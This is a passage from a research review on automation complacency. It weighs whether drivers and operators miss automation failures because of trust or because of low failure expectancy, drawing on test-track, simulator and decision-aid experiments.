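| Experiment 1 | 30 | Supervise a car designed to drive the whole route itself | None | Braked by itself | 6 drivers steered away |
| Experiment 2 | 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | To look at the road | Did not react | 5 drivers crashed |
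| Experiment 3 | 60 | Half an hour of training, including a warning that the car did not detect objects on the road | To look at the road, and for half the drivers also to hold the wheel | Did not react | 16 drivers crashed |

In the first experiment, drivers paid little attention to the road. Eleven of the 30 looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the object appeared. This fits the expectancy account, but the instructions had strongly implied that the car could manage, so these drivers may have expected no failure from the start.

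The reminders in the other two experiments got drivers to watch the road more. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the object, drivers had their eyes on the path ahead 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the first experiment. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than 8 seconds. If drivers failed to act only because they were looking elsewhere, the reminders should have prevented nearly all the crashes, but 21 of the 76 drivers still hit the object. The experiments had no group without reminders in a car that failed to brake, so they can't show how many crashes the reminders prevented. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel gave no further benefit, as 9 of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't have to.

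All five drivers who crashed in the second experiment had their eyes on the path ahead throughout the last 5 seconds. In the third experiment, about 38 per cent of the drivers who crashed (roughly 6 of 16) had glanced away at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who avoided the object (roughly 3 of 44). This difference would rarely arise by chance, so a brief glance away may have contributed to some of these crashes, even though the drivers were looking at the object by the end.

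Some drivers also seem to have looked without noticing. Four of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had not noticed the bag before the lead car swerved, although their eyes had been on the path ahead when the bag was visible on the curve. At least six of the 16 in the third experiment said the same. But the researchers used video to classify gaze only as on or off the forward path, and a driver can watch the road ahead without looking directly at a bag at the far end of a curve.

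The drivers' explanations suggest a cause other than inattention. Most drivers who crashed in the second experiment said they had not intervened because they trusted the car and thought it would act. Of the 16 who crashed in the third, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. After the drive, drivers rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who crashed gave an average rating of 6.2, and the others 3.8.

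This seems to fit the trust account, since the drivers looked at the danger and left it to the car. But the ratings are weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because drivers gave them after the event. Those who had just driven into a garbage bag without touching the wheel may have reported high trust to justify not acting. The drivers were also Volvo employees in a Volvo, with a safety driver on board. Some remarked that this was a controlled test and that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous.

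The drivers thought the car would brake or steer. This is also a low failure expectancy, because it means they put a low probability on the car failing in the next few seconds. Victor and colleagues describe the problem as one of expectation, since the drivers were attending to the object but wrongly predicted what the car would do. So the crashes count against the expectancy account only if it claims that expectancy affects where people look but not how they interpret what they see.

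Trust inertia is harder to find in these results. A capable car would be expected to deal with a bag in the road, so drivers had no evidence that the automation had failed until the car did not brake when it should have. In the first experiment the car began braking 2 seconds before impact. A driver in the later experiments who waited for it to do the same would have had less than 2 seconds to realise that it was not going to brake and to steer or brake instead. Even a driver who lost all trust at once might have been too late. High trust, or low failure expectancy, is enough to explain the delay, and slow-changing trust had little time to make a difference.

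Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that, among 76 drivers in the same kind of conflict, those who crashed were later at each step of their response. If they had recognised the need to act as early as the others but held back out of trust, the delay should have appeared only at the later steps. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study of partial automation, found a different pattern for ordinary hazards. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with automation than when driving manually, but the one significant difference in when they first fixated a hazard may have been due to chance. Drivers who looked in time but acted late could have been waiting for the car to respond, which fits trust and low failure expectancy equally well.

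The training in the third experiment might have separated the two explanations. Drivers who believed the training should have expected the car to fail at this kind of object, so if any of them still deferred to the car, that would be good evidence that trust is a separate cause. But the experimenters did not report asking drivers, just before the drive, what they thought the car would do about an obstacle, and some drivers had attended the class as much as two weeks earlier. Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of smooth driving may have overridden the training. If so, drivers moved quickly from whatever caution the class had produced to near-complete confidence, which should not happen if trust changes slowly.

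Three of the drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised early that they had to intervene, and two in the second said they had decided not to. These five drivers come closest to having discounted what they saw, but they might also have been unsure whether the experimenters wanted them to take over, or have misremembered a decision that lasted a second or two.

The second experiment also included an earlier failure. About 15 minutes into the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag, so there was little sign that the first failure had made the group more alert to the second. Slow-changing trust would produce this pattern, but so would trust that fell after the drift and recovered within 15 minutes, a possibility that Victor and colleagues raise. Drivers may also have learned only that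 the car sometimes drifts out of its lane, not that it might fail to detect a bag. When drivers did not intervene, the car eventually steered itself back, so they may have concluded that it could correct its own mistakes.

*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) followed 54 of the test-track drivers through the whole drive and found three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that were associated with crashing. Because these patterns came first, the crash cannot have caused them. This avoids the timing problem in comparisons of gaze around a failure. The behaviour may have contributed to the crash, or both may have resulted from something already present in the drivers, such as sleepiness or confidence in the car.

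## Why operators accept a decision aid's first wrong advice

Eye movements show only where an operator looked. Experiments with decision aids can come closer to showing what the operator took in. If the raw data stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, the computer's log shows which readings the operator opened before accepting the aid's advice. If the experimenters then stop the task and ask what those readings showed, the answers indicate whether the operator noticed that the readings contradicted the aid.

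In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick wrote that people follow an aid's wrong advice (a commission error) either because they don't look for other information or because they discount it. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology later added a third cause: people look at the information but don't notice that it contradicts the advice. A log of what operators checked and a few questions about what they saw can distinguish these causes.

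| Cause of the error | What the log shows | What the operator reports afterwards | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | The operator did not open all the decisive readings | Not needed to identify the cause | Low failure expectancy, or trust that makes checking seem unnecessary |
| Looking without noticing | The operator opened all of them | Cannot say correctly what they showed | Low failure expectancy or trust, if either makes people read less attentively |
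| Discounting | The operator opened all of them | Describes the contradiction correctly | Trust that outlasts the evidence against it |

An alarm often accompanies a decision aid's advice, so the operator already knows that something is wrong. In the engine-monitoring experiments, by contrast, a gauge could fail without any signal while participants were busy with the joystick. Experiments with decision aids are therefore more useful for studying how people treat contradictory evidence than how often they check automation that gives no signal.

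### A wrong diagnosis in a spacecraft cabin

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system that controlled oxygen, pressure and other conditions. The students first spent about four hours learning to diagnose and repair seven kinds of fault by hand, and had to pass a test on another day before they could take part.

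In the main session, a red alarm came on whenever a fault occurred, and a decision aid proposed a diagnosis. If the student confirmed it, the aid repaired the fault. To check the diagnosis, the student could click to open tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings, each of which stayed visible for 10 seconds. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

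The aid made no mistakes during a short practice trial. The experimenters nevertheless told students that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnosis before confirming it.

The session ended with a wrong diagnosis. For half the students this was the aid's first mistake, and for the other half it was the second, because the aid had also misdiagnosed the first fault. Before the final mistake, students received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. The experimenters told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so that nobody could tell when the session would end. The table also shows the chance of failure that each group should have expected under the rule of succession.

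| History before the final wrong diagnosis (22 students each) | Expected chance of failure | Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 correct | 0.14 | 6 (27.3 per cent) |
| 20 correct | 0.05 | 3 (13.6 per cent) |
| 1 wrong, then 5 correct | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 wrong, then 20 correct | 0.09 | 2 (9.1 per cent) |

Overall, 9 of the 44 students with no earlier failure (20.4 per cent) made a commission error, compared with 2 of the 44 who had already seen the aid fail (4.5 per cent). Even students who accepted the early wrong diagnosis would have learned that the aid had failed, because the alarm stayed red until they chose the correct repair.

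In most research on first failures, participants have had less practice at the first failure than at later ones. This comparison avoids that weakness because one group had its first failure at almost the same point in the session as another group had its second. Practice with the task therefore can't explain why the group on its second failure did better.

However, the counts are small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a probability of about 5 per cent that a difference as large as 9 against 2 would arise by chance. If one of the nine students had rejected the diagnosis, the probability would be 9 per cent.

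### What the eleven students had seen

Six of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other five had opened them all, but when the experimenters asked what they had seen, four could not report it correctly. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid.

Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. A normal flow would have indicated the fault that the aid wrongly proposed, so these students described what they would have seen if the aid had been right. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed that he had opened both. The student who knew about the contradiction could give no clear reason for accepting the diagnosis.

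Poor memory alone is unlikely to explain the four cases. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked. But the students who accepted it answered the questions after committing to it. They might have briefly noticed that the flow was low, then inferred from the diagnosis what it should have been and reported that instead. The answers therefore make looking without noticing likely but do not prove it.

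Low failure expectancy and trust that directs attention could explain the six incomplete checks equally well. Reichenbach and colleagues did not break the causes down by group, so it is unclear whether an earlier failure mainly prevented incomplete checks or mainly helped students notice what they opened.

Both accounts are also consistent with students looking at the data without noticing that the advice is wrong. These cases show that failing to open the data is not the only reason students accept wrong advice.

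Discounting the evidence is the behaviour that would most clearly support the trust account, but students hardly ever did it in this task. At least 78 students noticed that something was wrong with the diagnosis. Of these, 77 rejected it and only one accepted it anyway. Even if the four students who misreported the readings had also noticed the contradiction, only 5 out of 82, or 6 per cent, would have discounted it.

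According to the researchers, the readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis, so low failure expectancy would not have justified discounting them. Suppose that after 20 correct diagnoses a student put the chance that the aid was wrong at 1 in 22, as the rule of succession gives, and expected to misread a display once in 100 times. A single contradictory reading should then have raised the student's estimate to more than 80 per cent.

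Students knew how to interpret the readings, so they had good reason to trust what they saw. People may defer to the aid more often when they are less confident in their own evidence, as in Yang and colleagues' memory test.

The warning gave students a reason to expect mistakes, so the error rates could be higher among operators who have had no such warning. It also made checking part of the job. Students who would otherwise have accepted a diagnosis at once may have opened the readings only to comply, and paid little attention to them. If so, the warning turned some incomplete checks into looking without noticing, and the proportions of 6, 4 and 1 would not hold where checking is optional.

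### Opening the readings without studying them

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the experiment with 88 students again, along with another that used the same kind of task. The two papers' matching results for those 88 students are therefore not a replication, but the additional experiment is separate evidence about how people look without noticing.

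Fifty-six students took part, 14 in each of four groups. One group diagnosed every fault by hand, and the other three each used a different aid. The first aid only proposed a diagnosis, the second also recommended what to do, and the third also carried out the recommended actions once the student agreed. The aid made its first mistake after 18 correct diagnoses in three 40-minute blocks.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43 per cent) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students working by hand identified the same fault correctly, so it was not too hard to diagnose. Between five and seven students in each aided group accepted the aid's mistake, so it made no clear difference how much the aid did.

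Of the 18 students who accepted the aid's first wrong advice, 11 had opened all the readings they needed. They differed from the students who caught the mistake mainly in how long they spent on each reading. While the aid was right, both groups spent about the same time per reading. When it was wrong, those who caught the mistake slowed down sharply, while those who accepted it kept their usual pace.

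The students who looked longer probably noticed first that something did not fit, and then spent the extra time working out what was wrong. The others did not slow down, which suggests that they saw no contradiction, since someone who saw one would probably have paused to decide whether to believe the aid. Manzey and colleagues concluded that most of these students had not processed the readings they opened. The experimenters did not ask about the readings this time, so they could not rule out that some students noticed the contradiction and quickly dismissed it.

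The log also shows that, as the session went on, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93.5 per cent of the essential ones. This fits the expectancy account's prediction that people check less as successes accumulate, but the students mainly cut redundant checks. Manzey and colleagues regard this as more efficient, and it did no harm as long as students read the essential data properly.

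Students also skipped more of the required checks when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6 per cent when they needed only two readings to confirm a diagnosis, but 91.1 per cent for the most complex faults, where they also had to intervene in the system and see how it responded. Students with the most automated aid were especially likely to skip these interventions. The aid had been right about simple and complex faults alike, so its record can't explain why students checked the complex ones less thoroughly.

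### Trust and checking after a failure

Reichenbach and colleagues also asked students to rate their trust in the aid on a 10-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. They hid the question among others about the rest of the system. They compared trust over time in the two groups that received 20 correct diagnoses.

Students who had not seen a failure began with fairly high trust, which rose over the first three blocks. After the aid's mistake at the end, their trust fell sharply to slightly below its starting level, so a single failure cancelled the gain from 20 successes. If trust fell slowly, those successes should have kept it well above that level.

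The actual fall may have been larger. The programme stopped as soon as students accepted or rejected the diagnosis, so the three who accepted it did not see the alarm stay red and may not have known that the aid had failed. But questions about how they had checked the diagnosis could have made students doubt the aid more than the failure did.

Trust recovered slowly among students who saw a failure at the start. Their ratings were still low after five correct diagnoses, rose over the next ten, but never quite reached those of the other group. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. Lee and Moray also found that trust recovers slowly after a fault. But since students gave no rating immediately after the early failure, their trust could have initially fallen much further than the ratings show.

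The second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first. By then the students had less trust in the aid to lose and already knew that it could fail, so the smaller drop does not show that their trust had become harder to change.

The researchers had expected two feedback loops. In the first, correct advice raises trust, higher trust reduces checking, and an operator who checks less without bad consequences learns to check even less. In the second, failures lower trust and increase checking. Students who had seen no failure did not follow the first loop. Their trust rose, but they opened 92.0 per cent of the essential readings on average, with no significant decline over the four blocks.

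Students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed. If every diagnosis needed three readings, a student in this group would omit a reading about once in every 13 diagnoses, compared with about once in every 4 for a student in the clean-record group. The students who had seen a failure kept up their checking throughout the session while their trust recovered.

Learned expectancy is also hard to reconcile with this result. Under the rule of succession, 20 correct diagnoses after a failure should greatly reduce the expected chance of another, so checking should have declined. Students may have adopted a rule of checking everything after the failure and kept to it because it took only a few clicks. Checking was so close to complete that any later increase would have been hard to detect, although there was plenty of room for a decline. Reichenbach and colleagues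 collected ratings of the aid's reliability, which are closer to failure expectancy than trust ratings are, but reported only the trust ratings.

The number of correct diagnoses before the wrong one had no significant effect on errors. Among students with no earlier failure, fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, the opposite of what simple expectancy learning predicts. But with 22 students in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the longer run ranges from a fall of about 36 percentage points to a rise of about 11. A large increase in errors is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

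Students who worked for longer also had more practice at reading the displays, which may have offset any harm from the run without failures. Or failure expectancy may have settled before the session began, because everyone had heard that the aid was reliable but imperfect and had then seen it work in practice.

Whether students had ever seen a failure seems to have mattered more than how many successes they had seen. Under the rule of succession, a student who had seen 5 successes and no failures should expect a failure more than one who had seen an early failure followed by 20 successes. Yet 6 of the 22 students with 5 successes accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 22 with the early failure. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size, but its direction fits the N-SEEV modellers' suggestion that an event nobody has experienced differs in kind from a rare one. If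 so, hearing that an aid can fail prepares people much less well than seeing it fail.

### Experience of one kind of failure

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this difference between warning and experience in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They analysed results from 23 engineering students using an earlier version of the life-support simulation. All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should check the system. For about half of them, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters made sure they learned of both failures.

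The main session had 14 faults. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and proposed a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. It handled the rest correctly.

| Error in the main session | Students who had only heard a warning | Students who had experienced missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Did not detect the tenth fault (no alarm) | 80 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
| Did not detect the thirteenth fault (no alarm) | 22.2 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
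| Accepted the wrong diagnosis of the fourteenth fault | About 74 per cent | About 74 per cent |

Among students who had heard only a warning, omission errors fell from 80 to 22.2 per cent between the first missed alarm and the second. This is a first-failure effect in the strict sense. Practice with the main task is an unlikely explanation, because a missed alarm in training also prevented most of these errors. If trust changed slowly, one failure should not produce such a large improvement. But the groups were very small, with about ten students in each.

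Experience of missed alarms made students look at the raw data more when the aid was silent, as the expectancy account predicts, and this may explain the improvement. In the log for the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, while the aid indicated no problem, students with this experience opened information about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the others.

It did not make them check diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the relevant readings, and almost equal proportions accepted the wrong diagnosis. By the fourteenth fault, when the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, most of the students who had begun with only a warning had also experienced a missed alarm, so this was not the first failure they had seen.

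Bahner and colleagues report that Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) found the reverse. In that study, wrong diagnoses during training led students to check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to look more at the system while the aid was silent. Together, the two studies suggest that people learn separately how likely an aid is to miss a fault and how likely it is to misdiagnose one.

Separate failure expectancies explain this easily, but a single attitude of trust towards the whole aid does not. Trust can also differ between functions, which Lee and See call functional specificity, and Bahner and colleagues interpret their results this way. Their results count against one general level of trust, but they did not ask students how much they trusted each function, so the results do not show whether trust or expectancy changed. The results also contrast with Foroughi and colleagues' suggestion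 that people form a single attitude to several automated displays. One difference between the studies is that missing an alarm and naming the wrong fault are different kinds of mistake, whereas Foroughi's displays did much the same job.

Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had already been checking less while the aid was right. Over the first nine faults, they opened 49 per cent of the relevant readings, while students who later caught the mistake opened 89 per cent. This difference appeared before the mistake, so noticing the mistake cannot have caused it. The difference is some of the best evidence that incomplete checking contributes to commission errors, although more able or conscientious students might both check more and interpret the readings better.

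In another study, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used the same type of task and found that 21 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had never seen the aid fail in training were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. Few of the participants who made all the necessary checks accepted the wrong diagnosis.

The experiments with detailed logs differ a great deal in how often people accepted wrong advice after a complete check.

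| Experiment | Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | Of these, students who had opened all the necessary readings |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | About 17 of 23 | About 20 per cent |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 11 of 18 (61 per cent) |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 11 of 88 | 5 of 11 (45 per cent) |

In Bahner's experiment, students routinely skipped many of the relevant readings, so most errors unsurprisingly followed an incomplete check. In the other two experiments, students nearly always opened the essential readings, and a larger share of the errors came from students who had looked at everything. Getting operators to open more data should therefore prevent many errors at first, but fewer as their checks become more complete.

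### Wrong advice and missing advice

A decision aid can fail by giving wrong advice or none. In their 2015 experiment, Wickens and colleagues had participants control a simulated environmental process, with or without an aid that helped them diagnose faults. After several trials of correct advice, the aid gave one group wrong advice and another group none. Because both failures followed correct advice, participants should have expected them about equally. Earlier studies of decision aids had not kept expectancy equal when comparing these failures.

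Both failures increased workload and made diagnoses slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. Wickens and colleagues interpret the slower and somewhat less accurate diagnoses when advice was missing as a sign that participants had become complacent while the aid was working.

Operators can make more errors after wrong advice than after no advice even if they expect both failures equally, so trust need not explain the difference. An operator who does not check the data can simply accept wrong advice, but has to work out the diagnosis when the aid gives none. Suppose that 30 per cent of operators would accept any diagnosis without checking, and that operators who work out the diagnosis themselves get it right 90 per cent of the time. If the aid gives no advice, everyone has to work it out, and 90 per cent are right. If the aid gives wrong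 advice, 30 per cent accept it and the other 70 per cent work it out, so only 63 per cent of all operators are right.

These invented figures show that low failure expectancy could account for the whole difference. To show that trust contributed, the experimenters would need to know which participants had checked the data and understood that it contradicted the aid.

Missing advice can be easier to notice than a missing alarm. An operator who knows there is a fault can see that the aid has given no diagnosis, but one who gets no alarm may not know there is anything to diagnose. This could explain why the loss of advice did only modest harm in Wickens's experiment, while 80 per cent of Bahner's students who had only been warned overlooked the first missed alarm. Whether wrong advice is worse than missing help therefore depends on whether the operator can tell that the help is missing.

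### When there is too much to take in

Some people accept wrong advice because they cannot make sense of the information they have. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had 60 people guide a simulated military convoy while watching for threats and answering messages from command. Over three missions, a software agent suggested 18 route changes, 6 of which were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from messages about conditions along the original route.

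The agent gave one group no reasons for its suggestions, a second group reasons, and a third group both reasons and the age of the underlying information.

| What the agent provided (20 people each) | Average number of wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Average time taken to accept a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 3.25 | 8.0 seconds |
| Reasons | 1.14 | 6.1 seconds |
| Reasons and the age of the information | 2.65 | 7.9 seconds |

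Giving reasons for a suggestion helped, but adding the age of the information removed much of the benefit. Wright and colleagues treated a quick decision as a possible sign of complacency, since someone who accepts a suggestion without thinking needs less time. By that measure, the group that made the fewest errors was the most complacent when it erred, so decision times alone are hard to interpret.

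*The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which appears to analyze the same experiment, compared how participants looked at different areas of the screen with how well they chose routes. Their eye movements suggested that the errors had different causes. Participants who received no reasons were probably complacent, while those who received the most information were more likely overwhelmed by it. Both groups accepted many wrong suggestions, but trust or low expectancy probably does not explain all the errors in the second group.

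The agent was wrong a third of the time, so these were mostly not first failures. Participants had also heard that the proposed route was at least as safe as the original, which gave them little reason to fear accepting a bad suggestion. Overload could still contribute to a first-failure miss. An operator who opens several contradictory readings but cannot work out what they mean may accept the aid's diagnosis because it is the only clear answer. A log would show a complete check, and the operator might be unable to report the readings correctly afterwards, so the error would look the same as one caused by inattention. Experimenters could distinguish overload from inattention by giving operators the same readings again, without time pressure or advice, and seeing whether they reach the right diagnosis.

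## Whether trust ratings predict monitoring

If trust causes missed failures, people who trust the automation more should miss more of them. If trust does this by directing attention, those people should also monitor the automation less. Low failure expectancy can produce the same correlations, so finding them does little to show which explanation is right. Finding no correlation is evidence against trust as a cause, provided the experiment could have detected one.

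### Trust and missed failures

Bagheri and Jamieson measured both trust and monitoring in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, published in Vincenzi's conference proceedings, *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (2004). Participants detected fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant, as in the experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues, but they did not report trusting it more.

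This is a serious problem for the idea that constant reliability causes misses by raising trust. If reliability affects detection only through trust, and trust and detection correlate at −0.5 among participants with the same automation, then trust must differ by two standard deviations between the groups for detection to differ by one. Ratings that correlate at only 0.8 with participants' real trust should still differ by 1.6 standard deviations, and an experiment with 12 people per group would detect that difference more than 90 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that participants had room on the scale to give higher ratings, and it doesn't rule out a small contribution from trust.

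Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found more support for a link between trust and monitoring. In two experiments, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The more reliable the system, the more participants trusted it and the worse they monitored it. Monitoring also got worse as participants gained experience with the system and when the displays were more demanding to monitor.

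Differences in reliability could have changed both the trust ratings and the monitoring scores without either affecting the other. Suppose two equally large groups use automation of different reliability, and the group with the better automation scores 1.5 standard deviations higher on trust and 1.5 lower on detection. Even if trust and detection are unrelated within each group, they correlate at −0.36 across all participants. To show that trust matters, researchers have to find the correlation among people who used equally reliable automation.

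Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, reports that operators who trusted automation more, were more confident and used automation more often monitored worse overall. The dissertation appears to describe the same two experiments as Bailey and Scerbo, but they found the inverse relation between trust and monitoring only when they pooled the experiments.

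Pooling may have provided enough participants to detect the correlation. If trust and monitoring were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as −0.3 would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time among 30 people, but only about 2 per cent among 60. But pooling can also create a correlation, just as combining groups with different automation can. If participants in one experiment trusted the system more and had a harder monitoring task, the combined data would show an inverse relation between trust and monitoring even if neither experiment did.

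Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether participants could detect a single failure over three sessions, which is much closer to a first-failure miss than most of this research. But each participant then either detects the failure or misses it, so a correlation with trust is much harder to find than with a detection rate based on dozens of failures.

### Trust and gaze

Gaze provides more data, because a participant looks at the automated display hundreds of times whether or not the automation fails. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (2016), Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues tracked the eyes of 35 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself while they worked on a visually demanding task. Drivers who reported more trust checked on the automation less often, and when trust rose during the session, checking tended to fall.

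The second finding is more useful because a driver's general tendency to give high ratings on any scale, or to look around a lot, can't explain why that driver's trust rating and checking changed together. But falling failure expectancy could have caused both changes.

A 2025 review in the journal *Human Factors* covered 22 articles on trust and gaze, and about half of them found no relation. This could mean that trust guides gaze only in some tasks, but small samples could produce the same split. If the true correlation were −0.3 in every task, an experiment with 40 participants would have a 47 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant correlation, so about 12 of 22 such experiments would not find one.

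*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which participants monitored a system with the help of automation, and analysed Lee and See's three bases of trust separately. Participants with higher performance-based trust looked at the monitoring task less. Trust based on how the automation works (process) or why its designers built it (purpose) showed no such relation.

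Performance-based trust is the part of trust most like failure expectancy, since both depend on how well the automation has worked. If trust affected monitoring through something other than expectancy, such as faith in the designers' intentions, purpose-based trust would likely predict monitoring. The result therefore fits the explanation that believing the aid worked well led participants both to look at the task less and to rate the aid's performance higher.

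Another possible explanation is that process and purpose ratings are partly guesses, because participants in a laboratory watch the aid perform but learn little about how it works or who designed it. Ratings that are mostly guesses are unlikely to correlate strongly with any other measure. An experiment that gave some participants real reasons to trust the designers would be a fairer test of purpose-based trust.

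Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, followed 75 people over three sessions. Participants did a tracking task of varying difficulty and monitored a system with an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time. The experimenters described the aid to some as automation and to others as autonomy, meaning a system that acts without human input. The overall pattern was the same under both descriptions: performance-based trust rose over time, process- and purpose-based trust did not, and participants looked at the monitoring task less and less.

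These opposite trends are weak evidence that growing trust reduced looking, because any measure that rises steadily over three sessions will correlate negatively with any measure that falls. Participants may have looked less because practice let them read the gauges at a glance, or because they were bored, while their trust rose as they learned what the aid could do. A stronger test would be to check whether the participants whose trust rose most also had the largest drop in looking.

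### More random eye movements

Trust may also be related to the order in which people look at displays. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, measured how predictable participants' eye movements were. Researchers usually define gaze transition entropy as

H = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here πᵢ is the share of looks that go to area i, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that an operator looking at area i looks at area j next. Suppose the areas are a joystick display, a set of gauges and a warning light. An operator who always looks at them in the same order has an entropy of 0, because each look determines the next. One who is equally likely to look at either of the other two areas next has an entropy of 1 bit. Both give each area a third of their looks, so entropy can differ between operators whose shares of looks are the same.

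Participants with higher performance-based trust had higher entropy, meaning that their eye movements were more random. Process- and purpose-based trust again showed no relation. Yamani and colleagues found this by reanalysing Sato and colleagues' data, so it is not a replication with new participants.

It is also unclear whether random eye movements are bad for monitoring. An operator with no plan may neglect the gauges for long stretches, but so can one who follows a fixed route that rarely includes them. In Foroughi and colleagues' experiment with near-perfect automation, participants who caught the false alarm had more complex scan patterns than those who didn't. If randomness and complexity are much the same, the trusting participants here scanned more like people who detect failures.

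### Five drives in an automated car

In most of these experiments, the aid made frequent mistakes. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used automation that worked without error until a single failure at the end. In a simulator, 45 drivers each completed five 25-minute city drives, a day or two apart. The car steered and controlled its speed, and the drivers had to supervise it.

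For 22 drivers, the car handled everything in the first four drives. For the other 23, it reached five limits in each of those drives, such as a difficult left turn or heavy rain. Each time, the car displayed a message and sounded a signal to take over, and the automation switched off 4 seconds later. Because these limits were announced, neither group had seen the car fail without warning.

About 19 minutes into the last drive, a construction barricade blocked the lane. The car did not slow down for the barricade or for a 10 km/h sign 50 metres before it. It gave no warning and still showed that the automation was active. At 30 km/h, a driver passing the sign had 5.79 seconds before impact.

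| | Drivers without takeover requests | Drivers with takeover requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Time with eyes off the road | About 20 per cent | About 20 per cent |
| Intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Trust did not vary with the total time drivers spent looking away from the road. Among drivers without takeover requests, trust was about one standard deviation higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first, but the time they spent with their eyes off the road did not change significantly. The group with takeover requests trusted the car less but spent about as much time looking away.

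The car's monitoring system may have prevented trust from affecting gaze. It warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for 10 seconds in any 30. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that these warnings kept the total time spent looking away steady. But drivers looked away for only a fifth of the time on average, and the second rule allowed up to a third. They had some room to look away more as their trust grew, although the warnings may have led them to stay well below the limit.

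The length of individual glances gives some evidence that monitoring got worse. Drivers without takeover requests made more long glances away from the road in the third and fourth drives than in the first, although the researchers did not test this statistically. In the fifth drive, before the failure, glances became shorter again. Nkusi and colleagues suggest that drivers knew it was their last session and expected something unusual. If so, their failure expectancy rose and their monitoring improved even though the car had given them no new reason to distrust it.

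That would be good evidence that expectancy can change gaze separately from trust. Average trust before the fifth drive was still well above its starting level. But nobody asked the drivers how likely they thought a failure was, so the explanation is still a guess.

Drivers with takeover requests spent more time than the other group looking at the instrument cluster, where the requests appeared. This counted as looking away from the road, and both groups looked away for about the same total time, so they must have spent less time looking at other things, such as the phone or the tablet. They were watching the automation more closely, but they could not have learned about the barricade from the cluster, because it showed the automation as working normally.

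Drivers who had received takeover requests responded faster to the failure. This is better evidence that the groups differed than the number of dangerous cases, 8 against 4, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 19 per cent of the time. The faster responses could be due to lower trust, a higher expectancy of trouble, or practice, since these drivers had already taken over from the car more than 20 times.

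The lower trust is hard to attribute to the takeover requests alone, because the groups took part in separate studies several months apart, and drivers in the group without requests already gave higher trust ratings before the first drive. Some of the difference may have come from who took part or what they had read about the system. Nkusi and colleagues compared groups and drives but did not report whether the drivers who trusted the car most looked away most or responded latest.

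### How looking changes trust

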